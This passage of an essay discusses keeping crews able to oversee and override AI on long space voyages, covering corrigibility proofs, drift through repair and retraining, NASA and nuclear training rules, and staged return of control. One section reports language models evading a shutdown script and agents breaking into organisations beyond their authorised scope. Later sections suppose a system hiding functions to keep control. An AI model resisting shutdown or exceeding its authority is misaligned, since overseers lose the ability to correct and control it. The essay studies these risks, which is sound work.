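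In 2024 the philosopher Elliott Thornley proved that the difficulty is general. Thorstad sets out the proof's six assumptions, including that the agent cares only about outcomes and not about whether it has tampered with the shutdown button. If such an agent prefers what it expects to happen when the button is not pressed, it will reliably try to prevent anyone from pressing it. If it prefers what it expects to happen after a press, it will try to press the button itself.

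Thornley proposes an agent with no preference between running for a longer or a shorter time. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that, unlike the off-switch game, this doesn't require any uncertainty about the agent's goal. *Corrigibility Transformation* objects that Thornley's approach can reduce performance and doesn't guarantee corrigibility, because the agent treats a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as a certainty. It instead proposes a way to convert any goal into one under which the agent accepts updates. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) adds that any agents or successors the system creates must also obey shutdown commands. On a ship, those would include the repair robots and every later version of the system's software.

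Thorstad thinks the case for expecting trouble stopping or correcting an AI is weaker than it looks. He gives the example of his dog, who picks up something disgusting on a walk and wants to eat it, but drops it when asked. The request changes what the dog prefers, and an AI's preferences might change in the same way. Thorstad also argues that the technical solutions greatly reduce performance, so designers should establish how serious the problem is before adopting them.

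Training an AI to accept correction may be more practical than proving that it will. *The Veto Variable* describes the AI researcher Paul Christiano's argument that rewarding deference and penalising attempts to avoid shutdown could plausibly make corrigibility stable. That would suit a system trained on Earth by people who knew how to test the result, but it is less reassuring if the system has to learn again in year 150, with a crew that has never trained an AI.

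People could correct the mistakes of a fully corrigible system, but it would also carry out a foolish order, or an order from a faction that had seized the override.

### Whether the ship still has the system it launched with

A test of corrigibility before launch applies only to the system as it was then. Over a long voyage, the hardware would age, the software might learn, and repairs could change both.

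Radiation can corrupt a computer's memory and damage its chips. *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel* (Hein and Baxter, 2018) lists protecting an onboard AI from radiation among the neglected areas of research. Engineers have made some progress with hardware that repairs itself. Centauri Dreams' *Self-Healing Circuits for Deep Space* (2013) describes amplifier chips at the California Institute of Technology that recovered after researchers destroyed some of their transistors with a laser. A separate circuit on each chip monitored and adjusted the amplifier's performance. *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals* (2026) applies self-repair to a neural network, a program that learns from examples by adjusting many numerical weights.

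This kind of self-repair aims to restore performance, but it may not restore every behaviour. A repaired network could forecast the scrubber's wear as accurately as before and still respond differently when the crew pulls the red handle, which might happen once in twenty years.

Repairing the rest of the ship can also require changes to its software. Project Daedalus, a British design from the 1970s for an uncrewed interstellar probe, would have used repair robots called wardens. Centauri Dreams' *Autonomy and the Interstellar Probe* (2013) describes how a plate fixed over a crack could block a warden's way to other parts. The probe's computer would have to foresee this and choose another route or another repair, and a new route would require it to change its own software. A rule against the computer ever changing its own software could therefore leave the ship unable to repair itself.

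The engineer Alex Ellery expects this problem to be worse than the Daedalus designers thought. In *Hybrid AI for Interstellar Missions* (2023), he considers it unrealistic for a starship to carry ready-made spare modules. He thinks it would have to make any part, including vacuum tubes for its electronics, on demand from about ten basic materials. If a ship did replace its chips with vacuum tubes, engineers would have to adapt the software to the new hardware.

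Ellery writes about robotic missions with no waking crew, but much of his analysis of AI would apply to a crewed ship. He divides the available methods into symbolic AI, which follows explicit rules, and neural networks. Universe Today's *Can the Computer for an Interstellar Mission Stay Sane?*, which quotes his journal paper on the subject, explains that symbolic systems are predictable but fail when a situation doesn't fit their rules. Neural networks can adapt, but engineers cannot easily tell how they reach an answer. They also need many training examples, which Ellery expects to be scarce in interstellar space. In his lecture abstract *Hybrid Symbolic-Neural Approaches to Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Missions*, he doubts that training in our solar system would transfer well to another.

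Ellery prefers to combine the two. In one method, programmers translate written rules into a network's starting weights, the network learns from new data, and software extracts updated rules that people can read. He argues that the initial rules keep later learning within boundaries and so ensure the system's future behaviour. That seems too confident, since learning from new data changes the same weights that hold the rules. Extracting the rules again is more useful, because the crew can compare them with the original list.

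Written rules contain errors too. Ellery gives an average of 11 bugs per thousand lines of released software. Space agencies reduce this to 0.11 by extensive checking, but at that rate a million lines would still contain about 110 bugs.

If the software never learns, the crew can check it for changes by comparing it bit by bit with a sealed copy from launch. After retraining, the two are supposed to differ, so the comparison no longer shows whether the system is safe. Suppose the crew retrains the system every five years for 400 years, and each retraining has a 1% chance of making it stop responding to the red handle. The chance that it still responds after all 80 retrainings is 0.99<sup>80</sup>, or about 45%. If the risk each time is 0.1%, the chance is 92%. These rates are invented, and the calculation assumes that nobody notices the loss and restores an earlier version.

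For an AI isolated for centuries, gradual change through damage, repair and retraining is a better-founded worry than insanity. Universe Today asks whether such an AI might go insane, like HAL 9000 in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and concedes that nobody can answer. No evidence suggests that isolation harms software as it harms people.

### How recent AI systems respond to limits

Researchers have begun to test whether AI systems allow themselves to be shut down. Thorstad describes an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026), who gave 13 language models a list of maths problems. Partway through, they told each model that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut it down. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, got round the shutdown and continued in 88% to 95% of runs.

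Clearer instructions greatly reduced resistance to shutdown. Telling the models to comply with shutdown lowered resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling them that shutdown took priority over every other instruction lowered Grok 4's resistance to 2%. In a follow-up by researchers at Google DeepMind, three leading models stopped resisting when they were told how to shut themselves down.

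Thorstad regards this as weak evidence about catastrophes. It comes from one harmless task, most of the remaining resistance came from one model, and some of it may have been confusion about the instructions. *ShutdownMod* (2026) describes a way to turn any record of an AI agent's work into a shutdown test, which could at least widen the range of tasks. The effect of wording is worrying in itself for a ship, because an officer who has a headache and is dealing with a failing air scrubber may not phrase her order as carefully as a researcher would.

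In 2026 developers also disclosed that AI agents had acted outside their authorised scope and affected other organisations. In July Anthropic said that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured security tests. In August OpenAI reported that its own agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. At the end of September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of a newer model that did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI has also reported that the reasoning of one of its models had become harder to monitor.

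These cases show that a system can exceed its authority while working on a task people gave it, even if it has no plan to seize power. To keep the software away from the door controls, for example, a ship's designers should not rely on instructions alone and could leave out the physical connection. None of these agents ran life support, so the cases do not show how often a ship's system would exceed its authority. A starship launched after 2300 would also not carry anything like today's models, though a Mars ship might carry their close successors.

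The developers were also better placed to respond than a crew would be. OpenAI could pause its most capable models for weeks because no one's air supply depended on them. Losing readable reasoning could matter just as much on a ship. Officers who used the system's written reasoning to decide when to pull the red handle would get no warning if that reasoning gradually stopped reflecting what the system did.

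## Keeping people able to oversee the ship for decades

After builders install an override, the crew has to keep training people to use it. This takes working hours, spare equipment and institutions that last through several changes of staff. NASA has detailed rules about the override, but nuclear power stations have more detailed rules about keeping people in practice.

### NASA's rules on crew control

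NASA calls a spacecraft *human-rated* once it has certified the craft as safe enough to carry people. NASA (2023) sets out the technical requirements, which it copied unchanged from an older directive. The crew must be able to monitor, operate and control a system if the mission requires it, or if doing so would prevent a catastrophe or a forced early return. They must also be able to override high-level automation by hand, unless switching to manual control would cause a catastrophe.

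The rule for steering is stricter. The crew must be able to bypass the guidance software and fly any path the vehicle can fly, because choosing among options the software offers does not count as manual control. NASA makes an exception for the part of a launch when leaving the planned path could break or overheat the vehicle.

The standard also requires alarms for faults that affect critical systems, even if nothing has failed yet. A fault is any undesired state of the system. The imaginary scrubber, whose panel stayed green while one bed weakened, would probably break this rule. NASA accepts that proving complex software free of dangerous behaviour is very hard, so it requires a way to limit the harm.

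Functions that keep the crew alive must work without help from Earth. NASA's software engineering handbook adds that they must also work without the crew, because everyone aboard might be absent or incapacitated. A scrubber can meet this rule and the override rule, but if it never needs human help, the crew has no reason to practise running it. An older NASA presentation lists manual control among the few requirements that are always disputed most.

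These rules assume a trained crew. NASA defines crew as people trained to monitor, operate and control the craft, and passengers as people with no task to perform. Everyone born on a generation ship would start as a passenger, and the standard would not require anyone to train enough of them as crew.

*Crewed Deep Space Systems Human Rating Certification Requirements and Standards* (Bayt, 2024) describes how NASA re-evaluates a human-rating certificate before each crewed mission, in case the craft or the mission has changed. That works for a series of Mars expeditions, but a generation ship flies only one mission, so its certificate might never come up for review.

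### What astronauts want

Anderson surveyed the people who would have to live with such systems. In June and July 2025 she invited 73 people from NASA's astronaut office and 50 from its office for analog astronauts, who take part in simulated missions on Earth. Of the 123 people invited, 27 began the survey and 25 finished it. Eight of the 27 had flown in space.

The survey described four scenarios, from routine checks to a hole in the hull. No one preferred fully autonomous AI, and nearly everyone wanted an override available at all times. The most popular role for AI was an assistant that carries out commands under supervision. In one scenario, 92% wanted the AI to be right at least 99% of the time. Respondents would accept only minimal risk from AI failures in life support, navigation and emergencies, but some would accept more in scientific experiments.

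The margin of error is about 17.6 percentage points, and does not account for people with strong views possibly being more likely to reply. Even the unanimous result is uncertain. If 12 of the 123 had favoured full autonomy, a random sample of 25 would still have included none of them about 6% of the time.

The respondents' comments varied more than the totals suggest. One respondent said they would trust an AI that outperformed people even if it could not explain every decision. Another, who had worked on ships' systems that were 20 to 40 years old, warned that engineers would lose knowledge if new systems left them out.

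The survey records the preferences of people who chose a dangerous job and trained for it. Their descendants on a starship might prefer to let software manage the air and spend the time on something else. Even someone who insists on having an override may be unable to use it well.

### Running the machinery by hand

The simplest way to keep a skill is to use it on a schedule, and US nuclear regulators require this. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Subpart F—Licenses*, a power reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts every three months. An operator who falls short must work 40 hours of supervised shifts, including a full plant tour and the shift handovers, before resuming the job.

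Operators also have to practise specific tasks, some of which they can do on a simulator:

| Interval | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Every year | An operating test; starting up and shutting down; controlling feedwater by hand; responding to a loss of coolant or electrical power |
| Every two years | A full retraining programme with a written exam; responding to failed instruments or a faulty automatic control |
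| Every six years | Renewal of the licence |

The regulations give intervals but no measurements of how much skill they preserve, and the evidence from aviation is indirect. US airline pilots must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the previous 90 days. But the pilots in the simulator experiment by Casner and his colleagues had more trouble with navigation than with controlling the aircraft, and the landing requirement does not make pilots practice navigation. For similar reasons, a ship's schedule should cover diagnosis as well as operation.

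Keeping one person in practice on one function with seven eight-hour shifts every quarter would take 224 hours a year, or about 11% of a 2,000-hour working year. Keeping two people in practice on each of 20 critical functions would take 8,960 hours a year. For a Mars crew of four, that would be 2,240 hours each, more than a full-time job, so the crew would have to choose a few functions to practice and rely on recent training for the rest. A ship of 1,500 people could keep ten people in practice on each of the 20 functions with the equivalent of about 22 full-time workers.

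Practice on working machinery can also cause accidents. A ship built to NASA's standard is safer to practise on, because the standard requires that one unintended action by an operator not cause a catastrophe, even if one part of the system has already failed.

### Drills with planted faults

Some emergencies are too dangerous to practise on real machinery, so crews have to simulate them. Trainers insert a fault without announcing it, then watch whether the operators notice, identify the cause and respond in time.

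The simulator has to match the machine as it is now. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Training, examination, and proficiency program* requires a reactor simulator to reproduce the reactor's most recent fuel load. The plant's owner must keep testing the simulator throughout its life and disclose any uncorrected problems before an exam. A ship's simulator that was built from launch data and never updated would teach apprentices in year 150 to run pumps that no longer existed.

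Auditors can also use planted faults to measure whether people are still checking. They could slip bad ration plans in among those the water council reviews, with a safeguard to stop them taking effect, and count how many the members caught. Catching ten out of ten would not be conclusive, because members who catch only 74% of bad plans would do that about 5% of the time. Thirty out of thirty would be much stronger evidence, since even members who catch 90% would manage it only about 4% of the time.

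A drill loses its value if operators know which fault is coming. Crews on a long voyage would learn the faults that trainers use most and pass them on, so trainers need to invent new ones. If the ship's system invents them, it will leave out any fault that its own model of the machinery lacks.

### Apprentices and tasks handed back

Apprenticeship teaches what manuals and simulators miss, but apprentices need real work that is easy enough for a beginner. A ship could reserve such work for people by rule. For example, only people might be allowed to change the filters on two of its ten air fans. Robots would do the job faster, so a council that forgot the rule's purpose might abolish it as wasteful.

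Software could also hand a task back from time to time. Once a week, the scrubber's software might give an operator ten minutes' notice to take over switching the beds. Regular handovers would give her practice at quickly working out what the plant is doing, which is what an operator who is out of the loop finds hardest. The drawbacks are interruptions and a higher risk of error just after each handover.

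If the software hands a task back to an operator but takes over again whenever a reading drifts slightly, she never learns to recover from her own mistakes. If the software chooses when to hand over the task, it could end up doing so only when the work is easy. A fixed schedule set by people would avoid that, and a few unannounced handovers would test her readiness. NASA's condition for an override applies here too, since nobody should be given a task when the transfer could kill someone.

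### Machines that people can repair

Practice is easier on machinery that people can understand. Builders could require that a competent technician be able to take apart and rebuild any unit within a day, without having seen it before, using the manual and the tools aboard.

Davies reports that the Project Hyperion jury gave the Orion starship entry an honourable mention as a thoughtful, low-tech design that emphasised passing on knowledge and technology. But the jury was judging a design on paper, and its praise doesn't show that low-tech machinery would keep a crew competent.

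Simple machines tend to be heavier and may use more power. Even with simple machines, a world ship might have too many parts for people to repair by hand. Simple parts can also form a complicated system, as in the Maeslant storm barrier.

### A fallback for the air

A ship could keep a second, much simpler way to run its life support, such as the clockwork timer for the scrubber beds. According to NASA's standard, an identical backup may be useless if unexpected conditions caused the failure, because the same conditions will disable the backup too. A backup of a different design can work well, but only if it is properly separate. NASA gives the example of several different backups that all get their power through one conduit, so cutting that conduit disables them all.

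The Soyuz capsule, for example, can fall back on a simpler ballistic descent if its main attitude control fails during re-entry. For the scrubber, a separate backup would be a timer with its own fan, battery and carbon dioxide meter. Breathing masks would not count as a backup, because under NASA's standard emergency equipment cannot make up for a lack of failure tolerance. It only limits the effects of a failure that has already happened.

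Unused equipment can fail without anyone noticing. If a timer breaks down at a constant average rate λ per year and the crew tests and repairs it every *T* years, the chance that it is broken when the crew needs it is

chance = 1 − (1 − e<sup>−λ*T*</sup>) ÷ λ*T*

If the timer fails at a rate of 2% a year, the average chance that it is broken when needed is about 1% if the crew tests it every year and 18% if they test it every twenty years. The test needs to include running the air with the ship's system disconnected, because checking only the timer would miss a broken fan.

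### Matching authority to danger

Anderson recommends basing the AI's authority over each function on how important the function is and how serious a failure would be, and testing the AI more rigorously where more is at stake. Her respondents' answers suggest that they prefer this approach. But the most dangerous functions often leave people the least time to act. NASA requires a spacecraft to start an escape automatically if it detects that its launch vehicle is about to fail, because waiting for a person would take too long.

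A sensible rule therefore has to depend on how much time is available and whether anyone can undo the action. The table shows an example for a generation ship.

| Function | Time before serious harm | The system's authority |
|---|---|---|
| Closing a door against an air leak | Seconds | Acts, then informs; people can reopen the door by hand |
| Switching scrubber beds | Days or weeks in a large cabin | Acts, then informs, while operators stay in practice |
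| Setting water rations | Days, if the reserve is large | Recommends a plan |
| Changing the rules on overrides | None | No authority to act or propose |

This arrangement takes little effort, but people can evade it by calling a function urgent, as the imaginary water council did. The ship's rules could require engineers to consider a larger buffer before anyone gave the system more authority. The table would also need revising whenever functions became linked, for example when software that controls doors to contain leaks starts to control them during riots.

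### Delegations that expire

Most of the delegations in the water example lasted until somebody voted to change them. They could instead expire on a fixed date unless the council renewed them. The regulators apply this idea to people by limiting an operator's licence to six years, and a ship could apply it to software. Each delegation would state what the system may do, when its permission ends and what happens then.

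The council would need evidence before voting on renewal. It could have operators run the function by hand for a month, then compare their results with last year's and with those from the first years of the voyage. The older results would help members see any gradual loss of skill that was too small to notice from one vote to the next.

Under the licensing rule, if an operator applies for renewal at least 30 days before a licence expires, the licence stays valid until the regulator decides. If a ship copied this rule exactly, the system could keep its authority indefinitely because the council never made a decision. The system should therefore drop to a lower level of automation when its delegation expires, even if the council hasn't decided.

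An abrupt drop in automation could be lethal if nobody can do the work, and a council facing that risk would have no real choice but to renew the delegation. The function could instead go down one or two levels at a time, with the software still giving advice. Renewal dates should also be staggered. If a ship had 200 delegations and each came up for renewal every six years, the council would consider about 33 a year. That is manageable, though members might approve them in batches without thinking.

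### Auditors with their own instruments

A council needs reliable information to judge the system, but most of its information comes from the system itself. An audit group would have its own meters, computers and archive, and report directly to the people aboard. For example, its members might compare the official carbon dioxide reading in the cabin with one from a portable meter they had calibrated themselves.

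NASA's Technical Authorities could be a model for the group's position in the organisation. They oversee programmes independently. Their authority comes from NASA's Administrator, and their funding is separate from that of the programmes they check. Bayt lists four senior officials, including the Chief Engineer and the Chief Health and Medical Officer, who must agree before a programme can depart from certain deep-space requirements. These arrangements show how to make oversight independent, but NASA's standard gives no measure of how many accidents they prevent.

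Fifteen auditors would make up 1% of a population of 1,500. They could still lose their independence, because they would have friends among the operators and the same workshop might build both groups' meters. They could also lose their own skills, since auditing also involves watching for rare events. Rotating auditors through the air plant would help them stay competent, but they should not inspect their own work.

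### How copies come to share one fault

A ship might carry three computers that check one another instead of relying on human auditors. If each computer is wrong 1% of the time and their errors are independent, two or more will be wrong at once only about 0.03% of the time, so a majority vote looks very safe.

Three copies of one program do not make independent errors. Suppose the software counts seconds since launch in a 32-bit number, which can hold about 4.3 billion values and so returns to zero after 136 years. All three copies would then have the wrong time at once and still agree, and nobody aboard could have seen this happen before.

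Copies can also share a bad sensor, a power cable, a set of training examples or a faulty update. Even a small share of common faults removes most of the benefit of voting:

| Share of each computer's errors that hit all three at once | Majority is wrong |
|---|---|
| None | 0.03% |
| 10% | 0.12% |
| 50% | 0.51% |
| All | 1% |

The remedy is to build systems that differ in their programs, sensors and power supplies. But different systems require more expertise among the crew, which matters especially on a long voyage. If the ship needs ten people who understand each system, three different systems need 30 people, while three copies of one system need only ten. A small crew might do better with one complicated system and one very simple one that everybody understands.

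When one of the three systems gives a different output from the other two, letting the majority decide keeps the air plant running but hides the disagreement. A ship could let the majority act for an hour and sound an alarm, so that people had to find out why the outputs differed. This rule fails if false alarms become so common that everyone ignores them.

### Villages and audits from Earth

People could check one another if the ship had several villages of about 1,000 people, close to the size of the early farming villages that Hein and colleagues used as a model. Each village would run its own air and water. One might let software ration water while its neighbour kept a human committee, so people could compare the results. A village could also wait a few years before installing a software update, so that others already using the update had time to find its faults.

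Separate villages would need a large ship, because a design for 1,500 people, the limit in the Project Hyperion contest, has room for only one. Each village would also have fewer people learning each skill unless the villages exchanged apprentices. They would still share a hull and probably a reactor, and rivalry might push them to automate faster. The farming villages provide no evidence about supervising software.

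Engineers on Earth could provide a slower check by running inputs from the ship's records through a copy of its system and looking for differences. One of Anderson's respondents suggested freezing the flight version of an AI so that it stays identical to the version on the ground, which would make this comparison much easier. Fifty years into the voyage, a year's wait for an answer would be too long in an emergency but short enough to detect a change that developed over decades.

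The ship's auditors would have to choose which records to send, because the audit would be worthless if the system being audited chose them. They would also have to include readings from their own instruments. People on Earth would need to fund the work for centuries and maintain a working copy of an obsolete computer. A Mars crew would benefit far more from the same arrangement, because answers would arrive within an hour and the people who built the system would still be working.

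### A yearly schedule for the air

The following schedule is an untested illustration. It covers air revitalisation (removing carbon dioxide and replacing oxygen) on a generation ship of 1,500 people. The ship's system normally runs the plant at level 7, which means it acts and then informs the crew. The plant has 12 licensed operators and six apprentices.

| When | What happens | Who takes part |
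|---|---|---|
| First two weeks of every quarter | People run the plant by hand, day and night | Two operators on each eight-hour shift, with apprentices |
| February | Simulator drills with ten planted faults, at least three of them new | All operators, in pairs |
| May | The clockwork fallback runs the scrubber for 48 hours with the ship's system disconnected | Operators on duty and the audit group |
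| August | Apprentices take apart and rebuild a scrubber bed | Apprentices, with an examiner who did not teach them |
| October | Written exam and practical test | All operators, the ship's commander and her deputies |
| November | Short test on reading the plant's displays | Council members |
| December | Vote on whether to renew the system's authority for another year | The council |

The crew runs the ship manually for eight weeks, or 1,344 hours, a year. Each operator works seven eight-hour shifts a quarter, the minimum for a US reactor operator. With two operators on duty at a time, this takes 2,688 person-hours a year, or about 1.3 full-time jobs.

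During those weeks the ship's system displays readings but gives no advice. If carbon dioxide passes a set limit, a simple alarm transfers control of the valves to the clockwork timer. The large cabin makes practice fairly safe. With 1,000 cubic metres of air per person, if an operator removed no carbon dioxide for a whole shift, its share of the air would rise by less than 0.02 percentage points. On a Mars ship with 25 cubic metres per person, the same mistake would raise it by about 0.7 percentage points.

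The results have consequences:

| Result | Consequence |
|---|---|
| An operator fails or misses the October exam | She stops running the plant until she has retrained and passed |
| Fewer than nine of the 12 operators pass | The system drops to level 4 for a year |
| Operators miss three or more of the ten planted faults | The system drops to level 4 until they pass a new set |
| The auditors' meters disagree with the system's readings for a day and no one can explain why | The system drops to level 4 at once |
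| The fallback fails its 48-hour run | Repairs come first; the system keeps its level but gains no new authority |

The rule for a single operator follows the newer nuclear regulations, which remove anyone who fails or misses the exam from licensed duties until they retrain and pass a retake. Reducing the system's authority when people do badly gives them more practice. At level 4, the software still monitors the air and suggests when to switch beds, but the operator writes down her own choice before she sees the suggestion, then turns the valve. She can compare her judgement with the software's several times a day.

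The threshold of nine passes is a compromise between false alarms and missed declines in skill. If each operator has a 95% chance of passing, the rule would mistakenly reduce the system's authority about once in 450 years. If skills decline until each has only a 70% chance, the rule would detect the decline in about half of all years, and would have an 88% chance of detecting it within three years. These figures assume that operators pass or fail independently, but if the same poor teacher trained all 12, they could all fail in the same year.

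The exam could become easier over time, because examiners who never met the first crew would set the standard by the operators they knew. The audit group could guard against this by keeping the first crew's exam papers and results, and giving current operators some of the same practical tests every year. If the first crew took an average of six minutes to find a leaking valve and the operators of year 90 take twenty, the decline will be obvious even if everyone still passes.

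## Taking control back after it has lapsed

Suppose nobody kept up such a schedule. In year 200 of a 400-year voyage, the ship's system runs the air, water and reactor, and the last person who switched a scrubber bed by hand died a century ago. The council now wants a *return of control*, the planned transfer of functions from the system back to people. Nobody has done this on a spacecraft. On Earth, a Norwegian company and the US Navy have both gone back to methods they had given up, but they could still find people who knew how to use them.

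### Norsk Hydro goes back to paper

On 19 March 2019, ransomware (software that locks files until the victim pays) hit the aluminium company Norsk Hydro. Briggs (2019), in *Hackers hit Norsk Hydro with ransomware. The company responded with transparency*, reports that the attack affected all 35,000 employees in 40 countries. The company refused to pay, shut down its network and switched its plants to manual operation as far as it could. Hydro reported no safety incidents that day.

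Two days later, Hydro estimated that its worst-hit business, which presses aluminium into shaped parts, was running at about half its normal capacity. Hydro's *Update on cyber attack March 27* put it at 70 to 80%, although one unit was still at about 20%. The other four businesses were producing normally, though some needed more manual work. Most of the company had to work without its computers for six to eight weeks, according to the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Ransomware taught key lessons*, and the attack cost more than 800 million kroner.

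The plants could keep going mainly because the machinery still worked. Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues (2022), in *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study*, point out that the ransomware did not directly affect the control systems. The factories lacked information, such as customer lists and order books. One Belgian plant still had its order information, because its sales manager distrusted the computers and printed out all the orders every Monday. The company had also rehearsed a cyberattack and kept backups separate from its main network.

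Some machines were so automated that nobody in the workforce had ever run them by hand. Retired employees came back to help, and staff took old manuals out of filing cabinets. There are no figures for how much output depended on the retirees. Halvor Molland, the company's head of communications, told the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority that he would not go as far as the newspapers that said the retirees had saved the company. He concluded that the company had removed "a few too many buttons" and should put some manual controls back.

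A spacecraft's crew would have a harder job than Norsk Hydro's staff. They couldn't leave the air system idle for long while they searched for a manual, as people can with an aluminium plant. They would also be taking over from the control system itself, whereas Norsk Hydro's had kept working.

### The US Navy relearns the stars

The US Navy deliberately gave up celestial navigation and later revived it. Celestial navigation means finding a ship's position by measuring the angle between the horizon and the sun or a star with a sextant. The dates below come from the Los Angeles Times' *In the era of GPS, Naval Academy revives celestial navigation* (2015) and Michigan Public's *U.S. Navy Brings Back Navigation By The Stars For Officers* (2016).

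| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1998 | The Naval Academy cuts its course |
| 2000 | The Navy begins replacing sextants and charts with computers |
| 2006 | The Navy ends all training in the fleet |
| 2011 | Training returns for ships' navigators |
| 2015 | The Naval Academy resumes lessons |

*Charting a New Course* (Arneson, 2015), the Navy's own account, says the academy removed the subject in 2006. But the Los Angeles Times quotes a local newspaper's June 1998 report on the cut.

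The Navy stopped teaching celestial navigation because officers had a complex electronic chart system to learn and limited time for training. It started teaching it again because an enemy could jam or hack GPS, and because it wanted officers to understand the basics of navigation. A skilled navigator with a sextant can find a ship's position to within about 1.5 miles, which is far less precise than GPS, but the method works when GPS does not.

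The Navy brought back only a little classroom teaching. Arneson describes three hours of lessons within an existing course, with slides, homework and tests, though nearly 600 midshipmen a year also encountered the subject on summer cruises. When an instructor asked a class of 20 who had ever found their position by the stars, one student half-heartedly raised a hand and another wavered. The Navy has clearly restored the teaching, but this doesn't show how many officers could now navigate without GPS.

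The academy also received materials from an instructor at the US Merchant Marine Academy, which had never stopped teaching celestial navigation. That kind of help can disappear within a lifetime. In the early 1980s, a retired Navy captain founded a group to keep the skill alive. It had more than 500 navigators at its peak but disbanded in 2002 because, he said, the old navigators had all died.

Being taught the skill doesn't guarantee that someone can perform it, either. In *An Exploratory Study to Measure Sextant Technical Skills* (2026), Leclerc and Obeng tested 34 working seafarers, from cadets to captains, who had all learned to use a sextant.

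| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Match nine parts of a sextant to a list of names | One person got all nine right; 21 got at least five |
| Pick out the three errors a user can correct from a list of nine | Four gave a perfect answer; ten handed in a blank sheet |
| Adjust a sextant by hand | All 34 declined |

The scores had no significant link with age, rank or how often people used a sextant. Leclerc and Obeng suggest that using one very often might weaken retention, but only one participant used a sextant every week, which is too few to support that. The written tests also covered names and types of error, so they are weak evidence of whether practice preserves the ability to take a reading. The study had no earlier scores, so it can't show how much anyone had forgotten. The refusals are also hard to interpret, since people may have been unable, busy or embarrassed. Still, a crew that relied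 on certificates would have counted 34 people as sextant users, though none of them had been seen adjusting the instrument.

### Finding out what the system controls

The crew in year 200 cannot ask retirees or another academy for help, so it would have to take back control more slowly, in an order that lets it catch its own mistakes. The order described here is a proposal that nobody has tested on a ship.

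The crew would start by inventorying every valve, pump and door, following the pipes and cables to record what moves each one, what powers it and which computer controls it. Drawings from launch would help, but after two centuries of repairs they would be wrong in places.

Asking the system for a list of connections would be much quicker. But the list would omit anything missing from the system's records, such as a bypass pipe fitted in year 90, and a system trying to keep control of a function could leave that function out. People can check the list by surveying a few randomly chosen compartments. If they find 20 connections there and the list has only 18 of them, about a tenth of the connections elsewhere may be missing too.

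The inventory should list the system's standing instructions, what each one requires, who gave it and who can cancel it. Otherwise the crew might take over a valve and discover only in an emergency that the system still has an old instruction to close it.

### Learning from the system

Rebuilding knowledge is the hardest step, because the crew must learn from the system they mean to supervise. The Maeslant barrier's managers could rehire its designers, but on this ship the system holds more knowledge of the machinery than any living person. Until the crew have learned enough from it, they can't check whether what they are learning is correct.

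Like apprentices taught by an AI, they can avoid part of this problem by testing lessons on spare equipment. If the system teaches that a scrubber bed fills up in five hours at a certain air flow, a trainee can time a spare bed at that flow with her own watch and carbon dioxide meter. She also has to calibrate the meter without the system's help, for example by mixing a measured volume of carbon dioxide into a measured volume of air.

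Nobody could check every lesson, so people would test a random sample. If 5% of the testable claims are false, checking 60 gives about a 95% chance of finding at least one false claim. If only 1% are false, the same chance requires checking about 300. People have to draw the sample themselves, because a faulty or dishonest system could steer them towards true claims.

Even if the AI has correctly answered three hundred questions about pumps and filters, that is only weak evidence that its claims about the reactor are right, and many tests on the reactor would be too dangerous. The crew could test some of the claims on a small scale model of the reactor, with an electric heater in place of the fuel. For the rest, the crew would have to rely on old documents and its own calculations, and accept that its conclusions might be wrong.

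### Deciding in parallel

Once people know enough to form an opinion, they can practise making decisions that aren't carried out. An operator records when she would switch the scrubber beds before seeing the system's decision, as she would at level 4 in the yearly schedule, but the system runs the plant as usual. At the end of the week she compares her decisions with the system's.

The scrubber question has a right answer, because a meter at the outlet shows when a bed was full. Water rationing depends on priorities, so keeping the hospital laundry open is not a mistake. Scoring people by how often they match the system would teach them to copy it. Only the system's plan takes effect, so nobody sees how the people's plan would have turned out, and the only forecast of that outcome may come from the system.

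Frequent decisions show whether operators are reliable much sooner than rare ones do. If operators make *n* independent decisions without a dangerous mistake, their rate of such mistakes is below 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 decisions without a dangerous mistake. A scrubber that switches every four hours provides that many in 500 days, but a council that sets rations once a month would need 250 years. The council could practise on old cases instead, since the ship's archive would hold 2,400 monthly ration orders by year 200. Members would see the figures from a past month, make their choice and then read what happened.

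Even 3,000 good decisions on paper don't show how people behave when a mistake could kill someone.

### Transferring functions and keeping a way back

The first functions to return to the crew are those where a mistake does little harm and people have time to correct it. The crew might start with the lights in a storeroom, then take over the workshop's water supply, then one of several air supply systems, and leave the reactor until last. Norsk Hydro could not take over in stages like this, because the cyberattack hit most of its businesses at once.

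If people ran the lights for ten years without trouble, that would show very little about whether they could run the air system, though it might make them confident. The council could also stop halfway and declare success while the system still controlled everything that mattered. Dividing the work also creates new faults. If people control workshop water and the system controls household water from the same tank, each may react to the other's corrections. The operators open a valve because the pressure is low, the system closes one because the pressure has risen, and the pressure keeps swinging. It would be safer to transfer control of a whole tank with all its pipes.

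At each step the crew needs a way to return the function to the AI, and should decide beforehand when to do so. For example, the AI might resume control of an air plant for a day if carbon dioxide stays above a set limit for an hour. A simple alarm that works independently of the AI should trigger the handover, because if the AI decided when the crew had failed, it could take back any function at any time.

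While people are in control, the AI can also become less able to take over again. If the crew fits new filters and the AI's settings still describe the old ones, it may run the plant badly when it resumes control. The AI should therefore keep receiving the sensor readings, and the crew should test handing control back before relying on being able to do so. The crew can wait years before doing anything irreversible, such as taking apart the old control computers for spares.

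All of this assumes the system is corrigible enough to give up control. The crew should start by taking back something minor, such as the storeroom lights, so that if the system resists, they find out before they try to take back the reactor.

### When restoration reduces the risk

A careful return of control is still dangerous, and leaving things alone has its own dangers. Let *a* be the yearly chance of a disaster that destroys the ship under the present arrangement, *b* the yearly chance after restoration, *r* the one-time risk of the change itself, and *T* the number of years left. If these risks are small, the chance of disaster over the rest of the voyage is about *aT* without restoration and *r* + *bT* with it. Restoration therefore makes the ship safer if

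*r* < (*a* − *b*)*T*

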